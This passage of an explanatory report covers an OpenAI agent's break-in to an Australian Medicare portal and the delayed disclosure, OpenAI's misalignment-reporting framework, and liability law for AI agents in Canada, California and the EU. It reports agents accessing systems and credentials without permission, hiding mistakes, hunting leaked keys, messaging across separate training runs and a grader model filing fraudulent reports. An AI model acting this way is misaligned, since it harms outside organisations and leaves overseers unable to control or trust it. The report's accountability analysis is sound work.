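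Even without the full story, Services Australia could have fixed the flaw, changed any exposed credentials and saved its logs before they were routinely deleted. Until the flaw was fixed, anyone else who found it could have used it too. If attackers had a 1% chance of finding it each day, they would have had about a one in four chance of finding it over the 29 days of silence. The true figure may be far lower, but the agency could not estimate it without knowing that the flaw existed.

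Waiting also did not produce a full account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement of 29 September said the model had retrieved some. A notice on 12 August would probably have contained mistakes as well, but the agency would have had four more weeks to correct them, using records that OpenAI didn't have.

An early notice could have been short. OpenAI needed to name the server, give the time and route of the break-in, list what it did not yet know, and ask the agency to preserve its logs. It could have marked the findings as provisional and sent corrections later.

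OpenAI could have telephoned the agency in August and waited until after the repair to announce the breach. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Their concern was reasonable, since publicity about an unrepaired flaw can attract attackers.

OpenAI also had a chance to tell the government in person when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles says Altman did not mention the incident. Altman could have told him at that meeting, unless the security team's finding had still not reached him after at least 20 days.

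### From a tip-off inbox to the prime minister's office

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am Canberra time (9.42am the previous day in San Francisco) to an address where Services Australia collects cybersecurity tips from the public. The five-paragraph email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

OpenAI used a channel that would have been right for an independent researcher who had found a flaw and not used it, even though it was reporting that its own agent had already been inside the server. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was also unacceptable. The email did state that the model had read internal files and created one, but describing the incident as a vulnerability made it easier to treat the email as a routine report.

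The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until Friday afternoon, about 36 hours later. The cybersecurity team checked the inbox once a day, so it should have found the email within about 24 hours. Either the team missed it during the check on 10 September, or it had already done that day's check before the email arrived, which is unlikely so early in the morning.

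On Monday 14 September the team began to test whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The agency also began strengthening its systems, and analysts kept investigating overnight. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

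McDonald and his team were the first people in government who could have escalated the email. They had good reason to check it first, because anyone can write to a public inbox and claim to be from OpenAI. But OpenAI had offered evidence, and a phone call to the company could have quickly confirmed whether the email was genuine. According to the Guardian, whose reporting Bot Mutiny summarises, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email arrived.

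The need to check does not explain the delay after 15 September either. The agency had confirmed the flaw and the Signals Directorate had been informed, yet the news took until 19 September to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Institute was an obvious place to ask whether the same agent might have entered other agencies' systems. A standing rule could have helped by requiring agencies to pass any report that an outsider has already entered a government system to the coordinator the same day, marked as unconfirmed.

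Such a rule would have shortened the delay by about eight days. That matters while a flaw remains unfixed, but OpenAI accounts for the first 83 of the 92 days it took for the prime minister's office to find out.

### What the agent read and wrote

OpenAI and the government agree that the agent entered non-public parts of the portal without permission, retrieved aggregate statistics, read internal material and wrote at least one file, although the details changed between accounts. Neither has found evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

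| | OpenAI's email, 10 September | Albanese, 24 September | OpenAI's spokesperson, 24 September | OpenAI's statement, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent read | Parts of internal program files and settings; a list of files | Public and non-public files | Aggregate health statistics and internal file names | Internal files, aggregate statistics, system information and source code |
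| What it wrote | One small test file | Files on an internal server | Not mentioned | Files |
| Credentials | No evidence of access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Retrieved |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No evidence so far of access to personal information | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The middle two columns come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, who spoke to the company as the news broke.

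These accounts of what the agent wrote do not necessarily contradict one another. The small test file may have been one of several, or Albanese and OpenAI may have used the plural loosely. The difference matters to whoever has to clean the server, because a test file that an agent creates and reads back is probably harmless, while a file that runs as a program could let someone back in. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no sign of ongoing access.

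The credentials matter more, because if they worked elsewhere in government, the agency needed to change them in June. In the part of its statement that Gibson reproduces, OpenAI does not say which system they opened or whether the agent used them. OpenAI said on 24 September that it was giving the affected organisations technical information, so it may have corrected its first account privately before 29 September.

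"No evidence of access" is also only as reliable as the records and the search behind it. OpenAI has the trace of the run, and Services Australia has whatever its server logged. Comparing them would show how many files the agent wrote and whether it opened anything OpenAI has not listed, if the agency still has its logs from June.

OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face breach shows why such a comparison should not depend on the company alone. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but gave them only a few days at its offices and limited their review to roughly the week of the breach. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. Services Australia has its own records and does not rely on that goodwill, so it is better placed to check what OpenAI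 says.

The activity at the other three Australian agencies was less serious, by OpenAI's account. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appears to have been public. At the Victorian Department of Health, they used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and settings, and OpenAI says it is unclear whether those should have been accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool, whose system returned internal settings and logs. News reports of four breached agencies therefore group one clear break-in with a failed attempt and two cases where whether a breach occurred depends partly on what the agency meant to make public.

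### The disclosure framework and the 19 cases

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, US time, together with six reports. The reports describe models that hid mistakes, searched for leaked access keys, uploaded files to public websites and left messages for one another across training runs that were supposed to be separate.

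The six reports did not include the Medicare break-in. OpenAI had known about it for five weeks and had emailed Services Australia seven days earlier, but the prime minister's office had not yet heard about it. Leaving it out was reasonable because the agency had confirmed the flaw only two days before and might not have finished repairing it. Still, the omission meant that readers could not rely on the six reports as a guide to the worst of what OpenAI knew.

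Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI says it will take no more than six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and no more than 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, will take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

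Counted from 12 August, the two shorter deadlines would have fallen on 20 and 28 August, well before the email to Services Australia. But the Medicare case involved a third party and required a complex investigation, so it would probably have gone on the slow track. Fried and Sabin report no fixed number of days for that track, even though it covers the cases where an outsider most needs to hear quickly. The deadlines they describe are also for publication, and Services Australia needed a private warning more urgently than the public needed a report.

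The route for overruled employees has a similar weakness. It helps if a middle manager is blocking disclosure, but much less if the executives want to keep quiet, as the unnamed employees alleged in the wiki case.

By 16 October, OpenAI's public page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, and the company had discovered or disclosed them months later. The four newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. The Medicare delay was therefore fairly typical of that period, though most of the 19 cases did not involve a government.

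One case was much faster. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation, and OpenAI published the case within ten days. By then it was monitoring all its training and evaluation runs. The case suggests that better monitoring can shorten the whole process, although it is only one case and may have been simple to investigate. It also shows a limit of that monitoring, since a model that checks other models can misbehave too.

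The count of 19 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on what OpenAI looked for, found and chose to publish. The framework favours disclosure even when it's unclear how much an incident matters, so the list may grow as monitoring improves, even if the agents behave better.

OpenAI calls the framework voluntary, and Chen told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes it will inform shared standards and regulation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover events like the wiki incident. He wants legislators to extend them so that the public hears about the next such incident, whichever company is involved.

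### Australia's response

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (The News International, 2026) reports that he apologised and admitted that the company's response had not been "good enough". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that Altman did not attend. OpenAI has also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local taskforce to respond to such incidents.

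OpenAI did some of the things an accountable party should do. It explained what happened, changed its training systems and offered something in return. But it chose the remedies itself, and it gave much of the explanation only after Albanese had made the incident public.

The government set up its own taskforce and a "rapid review" by its agencies. The incident has also strengthened its case for a dedicated AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. Judging by the timeline, that law would have to cover models that a company is still training and never means to release, because a law limited to products on the market would not have covered this one. It would also need to provide for a national contact who can act at any hour, so that a serious notice does not wait in a public inbox. And it would have to specify whether a company must report an event like the wiki takeover, where agents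 wrote thousands of posts on a stranger's website but caused no obvious injury or data breach.

Australia would also have to decide when the reporting deadline starts to run. European deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. A short deadline of that kind would have removed most of the 29 days OpenAI spent preparing its account, but none of the time before it noticed the break-in. On its own, such a deadline could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. To shorten the time before detection, Australia would have to require developers to monitor any training run that can reach other people's systems, or to keep such runs off the live internet.

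## Who is liable for what an agent says or does

OpenAI itself decided what to offer Australia after the Medicare break-in. If an injured person rejects such an offer or receives none, a court or tribunal can decide who is liable, meaning who has a legal duty to compensate them. An early ruling on a chatbot involved less than C$1,000.

### A chatbot's wrong advice on a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the reduction did not apply after travel. Moffatt flew at full price,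 applied within the 90 days and got nothing back. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

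The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Without the chatbot's statement, Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price.

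The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges. The decision seems to contain two $10 addition errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced price of the outbound flight, which together make the damages $20 too low.

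### What the small-claims ruling leaves open

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not explain why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. The tribunal did not need that explanation, because a screenshot showed what the chatbot had written and the airline's own page showed that it was wrong. A customer can therefore win such a case without a trace or replay of the chatbot's run, or any access to the model.

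The ruling has little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision and that courts do not have to follow it. The law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem "only rather superficially". The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

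The analysis is thinnest on negligence. A wrong answer does not prove that a company was careless, and the decision does not discuss how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. Another company might show that its agent had passed thousands of realistic test cases and that its staff were reviewing live conversations. That company might win under the legal test Rivers applied, although his remark that a company is responsible for all the information on its website suggests that it would still lose.

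Air Canada also relied on its terms of carriage but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal did not decide whether a contract could have protected the airline. The case did not involve an agent that takes actions. If the chatbot had paid the refund itself, the airline might instead have sued to recover money it had never meant to pay.

### When a vendor answers for an employer's decision

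Air Canada was the deployer, and the decision does not mention who built the chatbot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, tests whether the provider can be held liable. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12.55am and received a rejection within an hour.

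US discrimination law applies to employers, and the relevant statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Here "agent" means a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, not software. Workday was not going to employ Mobley, but Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent because they had given it part of the job of choosing whom to hire.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a discrimination claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to proceed against a company whose software screened job applicants for employers. She reasoned that rejecting applicants is a traditional function of an employer, and that a company performing this function for an employer can be liable whether it uses software or people to read the applications. Otherwise, an employer could delegate a discriminatory decision to a program,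 and the program's maker would escape rules that bind a human recruiter.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without a claim against the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable.

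The theory does not cover every software company. Law and the Workplace (2024), an employment law blog, explains that under Lin's reasoning the maker of a spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, even if the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, because the maker does not help decide whom to hire. A refund agent that decides claims acts more like Workday allegedly did than like a spreadsheet. But the theory depends on how discrimination statutes define "employer", so it would not automatically make the agent's builder liable for a wrong refund.

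Mobley's surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the software rejects older applicants much more often than equally qualified younger ones, a court does not have to know what the model computed in each case. However, a single applicant can't measure rejection rates and may not know that software screened the application. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives this as one reason there have been so few such lawsuits.

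A group of applicants has better access to the evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. In July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired later, and required Workday to identify the customers who used it. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, but Lin left that question for a later stage.

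On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss new claims in the lawsuit. Claims Journal reports that she held that California's discrimination law can cover applicants in other states and countries because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses indirect signs of disability, such as employment gaps, to reject people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

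None of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated. When a court decides whether to dismiss a case, it assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions. If it can prove that employers make the decisions themselves, the agent theory becomes much weaker. HR Dive reports that Workday also argued in January that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way. The plaintiffs were still making their age allegations in June.

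### The defence that California has barred

Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would now fail in California, where the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the model provider, the agent builder and the deployer. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

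In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to more serious cases, in which AI systems had encouraged children to harm themselves or take their own lives.

The new law bans one defence but does not create liability. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The injured person still has to prove a claim such as negligence, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.

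In the case of the $90 refund, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to ignore the failed identity check. It could still argue that the builder's software had supplied an old policy, or that nobody could have foreseen such a mistake. This last argument comes close to the one the law bars, since both may describe the same event, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

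Published test results may help claimants show that an agent's harmful action was foreseeable. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported that the model sometimes took destructive actions nobody had requested, so the company would struggle to argue that a later unrequested deletion was unforeseeable. This legal risk could discourage companies from testing their agents or publishing the results. If a company skipped a test, though, a claimant could argue that a careful company would have run it.

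### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known account of the problem of unpredictable machines in 2004. He argued that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns develops its own rules from data and experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in every new situation. If it then causes harm, nobody meets the condition for responsibility. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover them.

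An agent built on a fixed language model does not change its own rules as it works, but the argument still applies, because its builders can't list everything it might do. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that no single party controls every cause of an agent's failure, that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that existing law assumes a sequence of human decisions.

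Medsker and Virmani reject an agent's autonomy as an excuse for the people behind it. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at every step, while Kantian philosophers use the word for a being that can adopt moral principles and answer for them. An agent may be autonomous in the engineers' sense without being able to take responsibility for anything. Medsker and Virmani argue that when an agent deletes a production system, the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use can answer for those choices.

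This reply weakens Matthias's argument because deploying an agent does not require predicting each action. The shop can't know which refunds will go wrong, but it can use its test results to set an upper limit on how many are likely to. It can then decide whether the risk is worth taking, lower the payment limit and set money aside for mistakes.

Liability does not always require blame. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for an injury even if the keeper had taken care and did not expect the attack. Society can put the cost on whoever benefits from the risk and can reduce it, without claiming that they did something wrong.

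Basing liability on the choice to deploy leaves part of the gap open. Deployment usually involves several choices: the model provider offers the model, the builder connects the payment tool and the shop sets the $100 limit. The principle does not show how to divide the cost among the three. If it all falls on the shop, the shop may end up paying for a fault inside a model it had no way to examine. An injured person can also be paid without anyone admitting to having done wrong.

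### No-fault liability in the European Union

The EU has applied similar reasoning to manufacturers in its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive requires member states to make manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they took every reasonable care. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

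The directive counts software, including an AI system, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer may be the company that develops the software or one that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. A shop that only uses another company's refund agent is not a manufacturer, but a shop that sells the agent under its own brand could be. If the language model inside the agent is defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the agent's manufacturer or the model's.

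The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products marketed after 8 December 2026, instead of after 9 December. The old rules from 1985 still cover earlier products, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, makes an older product count as new. Safety rules for that type of product determine whether swapping the model behind an agent is substantial. Where there are no such rules, the swap is substantial if it was outside the original risk assessment and increased or changed the danger.

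A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. For software, this defence fails as long as the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. If an update makes a coding agent delete a user's private files, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the previous version was safe. The defence also fails if the manufacturer doesn't supply an update needed for safety. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, so an update that merely makes an agent forgetful, like the one to Claude Code in March 2026, would probably not make it defective.

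Warnings don't protect a manufacturer if the product is otherwise defective. OpenAI's advice to supervise Sol on long tasks would therefore not have been a complete defence. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by switching off a sandbox for no good reason. However, the manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable carelessness, and OpenAI offered full access as a normal setting.

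Manufacturers have one defence that resembles Matthias's argument. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what the company knew. A large enough test would probably find even a very rare deletion, so rarity alone is a weak defence.

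### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person would have little chance of winning if they had to explain how a model works internally. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can also require the manufacturer to present technical records in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

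The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. For example, a product breaks such a rule if it lacks the means to keep legally required logs. Some of those requirements come from the EU AI Act, which regulates companies before anyone is hurt.

Sometimes the evidence is available but too complex for the claimant to use. If this makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, the causal link or both, the court must presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive lists machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proving their case is excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

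These rules make failure attribution, on which even careful investigators often disagree, less important. A claimant under the directive only has to show that the product was probably defective and probably caused the damage, without identifying the step that caused the failure. Showing this is still difficult without records, and a court order can't recover logs that the provider has already deleted.

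### Losses the directive does not cover

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. The directive would therefore not cover many of the harms that agents have caused or might cause, even if they happened in the EU and involved a product marketed after 8 December 2026.

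| Case | Main loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt's fare, or the $90 refund | Money | No |
| Mobley's job applications | Unequal treatment | No |
| Replit and PocketOS deletions | Business data | No |
| Deletion of a user's home directory | Private and work files | Possibly, for private files that the user can't restore free of charge |
| Wrong renewal of a prescription | Injury to a patient | Yes, if a defect in the agent caused it |
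| Medicare portal break-in | A public agency's time and security | No |

People with other losses can still sue under national law, such as for negligence or breach of contract, but the directive does not help them prove their claims. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. The Act may prevent some harm, but a company's duties to regulators do not by themselves entitle a rejected job applicant to compensation.

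Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm before commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. First use in a commercial activity can count as putting into service, so a court might have to decide whether a training run qualifies.

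### How contracts move the cost

Whoever is liable to the injured person pays first, but contracts between the companies often determine who bears the cost in the end. Two common terms are a cap on how much a party has to pay and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, such as Doctronic's promise to cover claims against Utah's agencies.

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent send 100 wrong payments of $90 each day, and the shop notices after 20 days. By then it has lost $180,000. If the builder charges $4,000 a month and has capped its liability at a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $48,000 and bears the other $132,000. The builder may be unable to recover anything from the model provider under their contract, even if the provider's change to the model caused the fault and only the provider could have prevented it.

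The wording also determines how much the shop has to explain. If the builder promises to pay for losses "caused by defects in the software", the shop must show that the software was at fault, rather than its own policy or the customer's forged documents. If the builder instead agrees to pay for every refund sent after a failed identity check, whatever the cause, the payment log would be enough to settle most disputes. The builder would charge more for this promise, but would also have good reason to make the payment tool reject such refunds. A shop that accepts the narrower promise should at least get the right to see the builder's traces and require the builder to keep them long enough to investigate.

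A manufacturer can't use these contracts to exclude or reduce its liability to an injured person under the European directive. After paying, it can seek repayment from another liable company, such as the maker of a defective component. But a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that firm. The injured person still receives the full amount, and the manufacturer bears the cost.

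The Product Liability Directive does not cover financial losses, which leaves banks and sellers more room to set their own terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would have to bear any resulting losses. A customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account might try to recover it from the company that sold the agent, but the claim would depend on that company's terms and on national law.

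## Duties before and after release in EU and Singapore rules

Liability law decides who pays after an agent has harmed someone. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also gives companies duties before an agent's release and while it is in use. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight sensitive areas in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.

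Suppose a retail chain buys an agent that screens applications for shop jobs. The agent reads each CV, emails applicants for missing details and ranks them for a human recruiter. A software vendor built the agent on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor is the agent's provider and the retailer is its deployer.

| Stage | Duty | Who has it | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, assess the agent | Vendor | 9, 12, 14, 43 |
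| In use | Supervise the agent, keep its logs, suspend it if it is dangerous | Retailer | 26 |
| In use | Collect and review experience from all customers | Vendor | 72 |
| After a serious incident | Report to the authorities | Vendor, with early warning from the retailer | 73 |
| After a decision | Explain it to the applicant | Retailer | 86 |

### Before the agent goes live

Article 9 requires the vendor to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep reviewing them for as long as the agent is in use. For example, the screening agent might rank older applicants lower for no good reason, or follow instructions an applicant has hidden in a CV. The article covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the agent's design or by giving the retailer technical information.

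Article 12 requires the agent to be able to record events automatically, and Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the vendor must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The retailer's later duties depend on these features. For example, if the agent stores only its final ranking, a recruiter can't check whether it misread a CV.

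The vendor then checks the agent against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the European Commission, the vendor of a recruitment agent does this without an outside assessor. The vendor knows the agent best but also wants to sell it. The Commission can later require outside assessment for such agents, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

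The vendor may also test the agent on real applicants before putting it on the market, as long as it follows a testing plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends this option to more regulated products. It also gives member states until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company and an authority agree on a plan for supervised testing. These sandboxes resemble Utah's arrangement with Doctronic, but the Act has no general equivalent of Utah's rule that doctors must review 250 prescriptions before the agent gets more freedom.

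### When a change requires a new assessment

An agent needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives as examples a new operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and a change in the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, its changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

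CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies these rules to a retailer's screening system. The system's first assessment covers ranking outside candidates for entry-level jobs. The HR department then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, unless the changes were anticipated in the first assessment.

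Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Any of these could change who gets an interview. For the new model, CERRE says the classification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the update or whether the exception for learning systems applies.

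The vendor can therefore choose how broadly to describe the system at the start. A broad description may avoid repeated assessments, but the vendor then has to show that the agent is safe across more uses and versions. A narrow description is easier to justify, but more changes will need assessment later. The retailer may have to assess them, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its new provider and take on the vendor's duties.

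A company can also become a provider by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. If the retailer builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't changed the model. It is less clear whether this applies if recruiters use the assistant only to summarise CVs and compare candidates, and do the ranking themselves.

The European Union now requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documents, a description of known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores such a restriction could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

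Assessing each system separately can also miss faults that arise between systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise alarms on the ward. The ward system uses that risk score to set how sensitive its alarms are. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system may perform worse because its makers validated it with the old scores. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. Agents that pass work to one another could have the same problem.

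### The retailer's duties during use

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the retailer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The retailer must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants that they are subject to one.

The retailer must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend the agent. This stopping rule is stronger than the one in Doctronic's contract with Utah, which leaves the decision to pause with the company or the office, but it still depends on someone at the retailer recognising the risk.

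Companies may find this duty hard to document. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the decisions that person may make, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the agent behaved abnormally. IAPP also says that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot show that these cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

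Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short to detect discrimination. Suppose the agent shortlists 30% of younger applicants but only 20% of equally qualified older ones. By the sample-size formula used for software regressions, a test needs about 290 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the retailer receives 40 applications a month from older people, it needs more than seven months of records. It could keep the logs longer, or delete personal details and keep monthly totals, but it could not re-examine individual decisions from the totals.

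### Monitoring by the vendor and incident reports

One retailer may see too few applications to notice a problem that is obvious across 50 customers. Article 72 therefore requires the vendor to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and review experience from the agent's use so that it can correct faults. The original Act provided for a binding template for these plans by February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The Omnibus replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, which the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027. Vendors will have three months to use it before the duties for recruitment systems begin.

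Some failures also require a report to the authorities. The Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the screening agent could fall into the last group.

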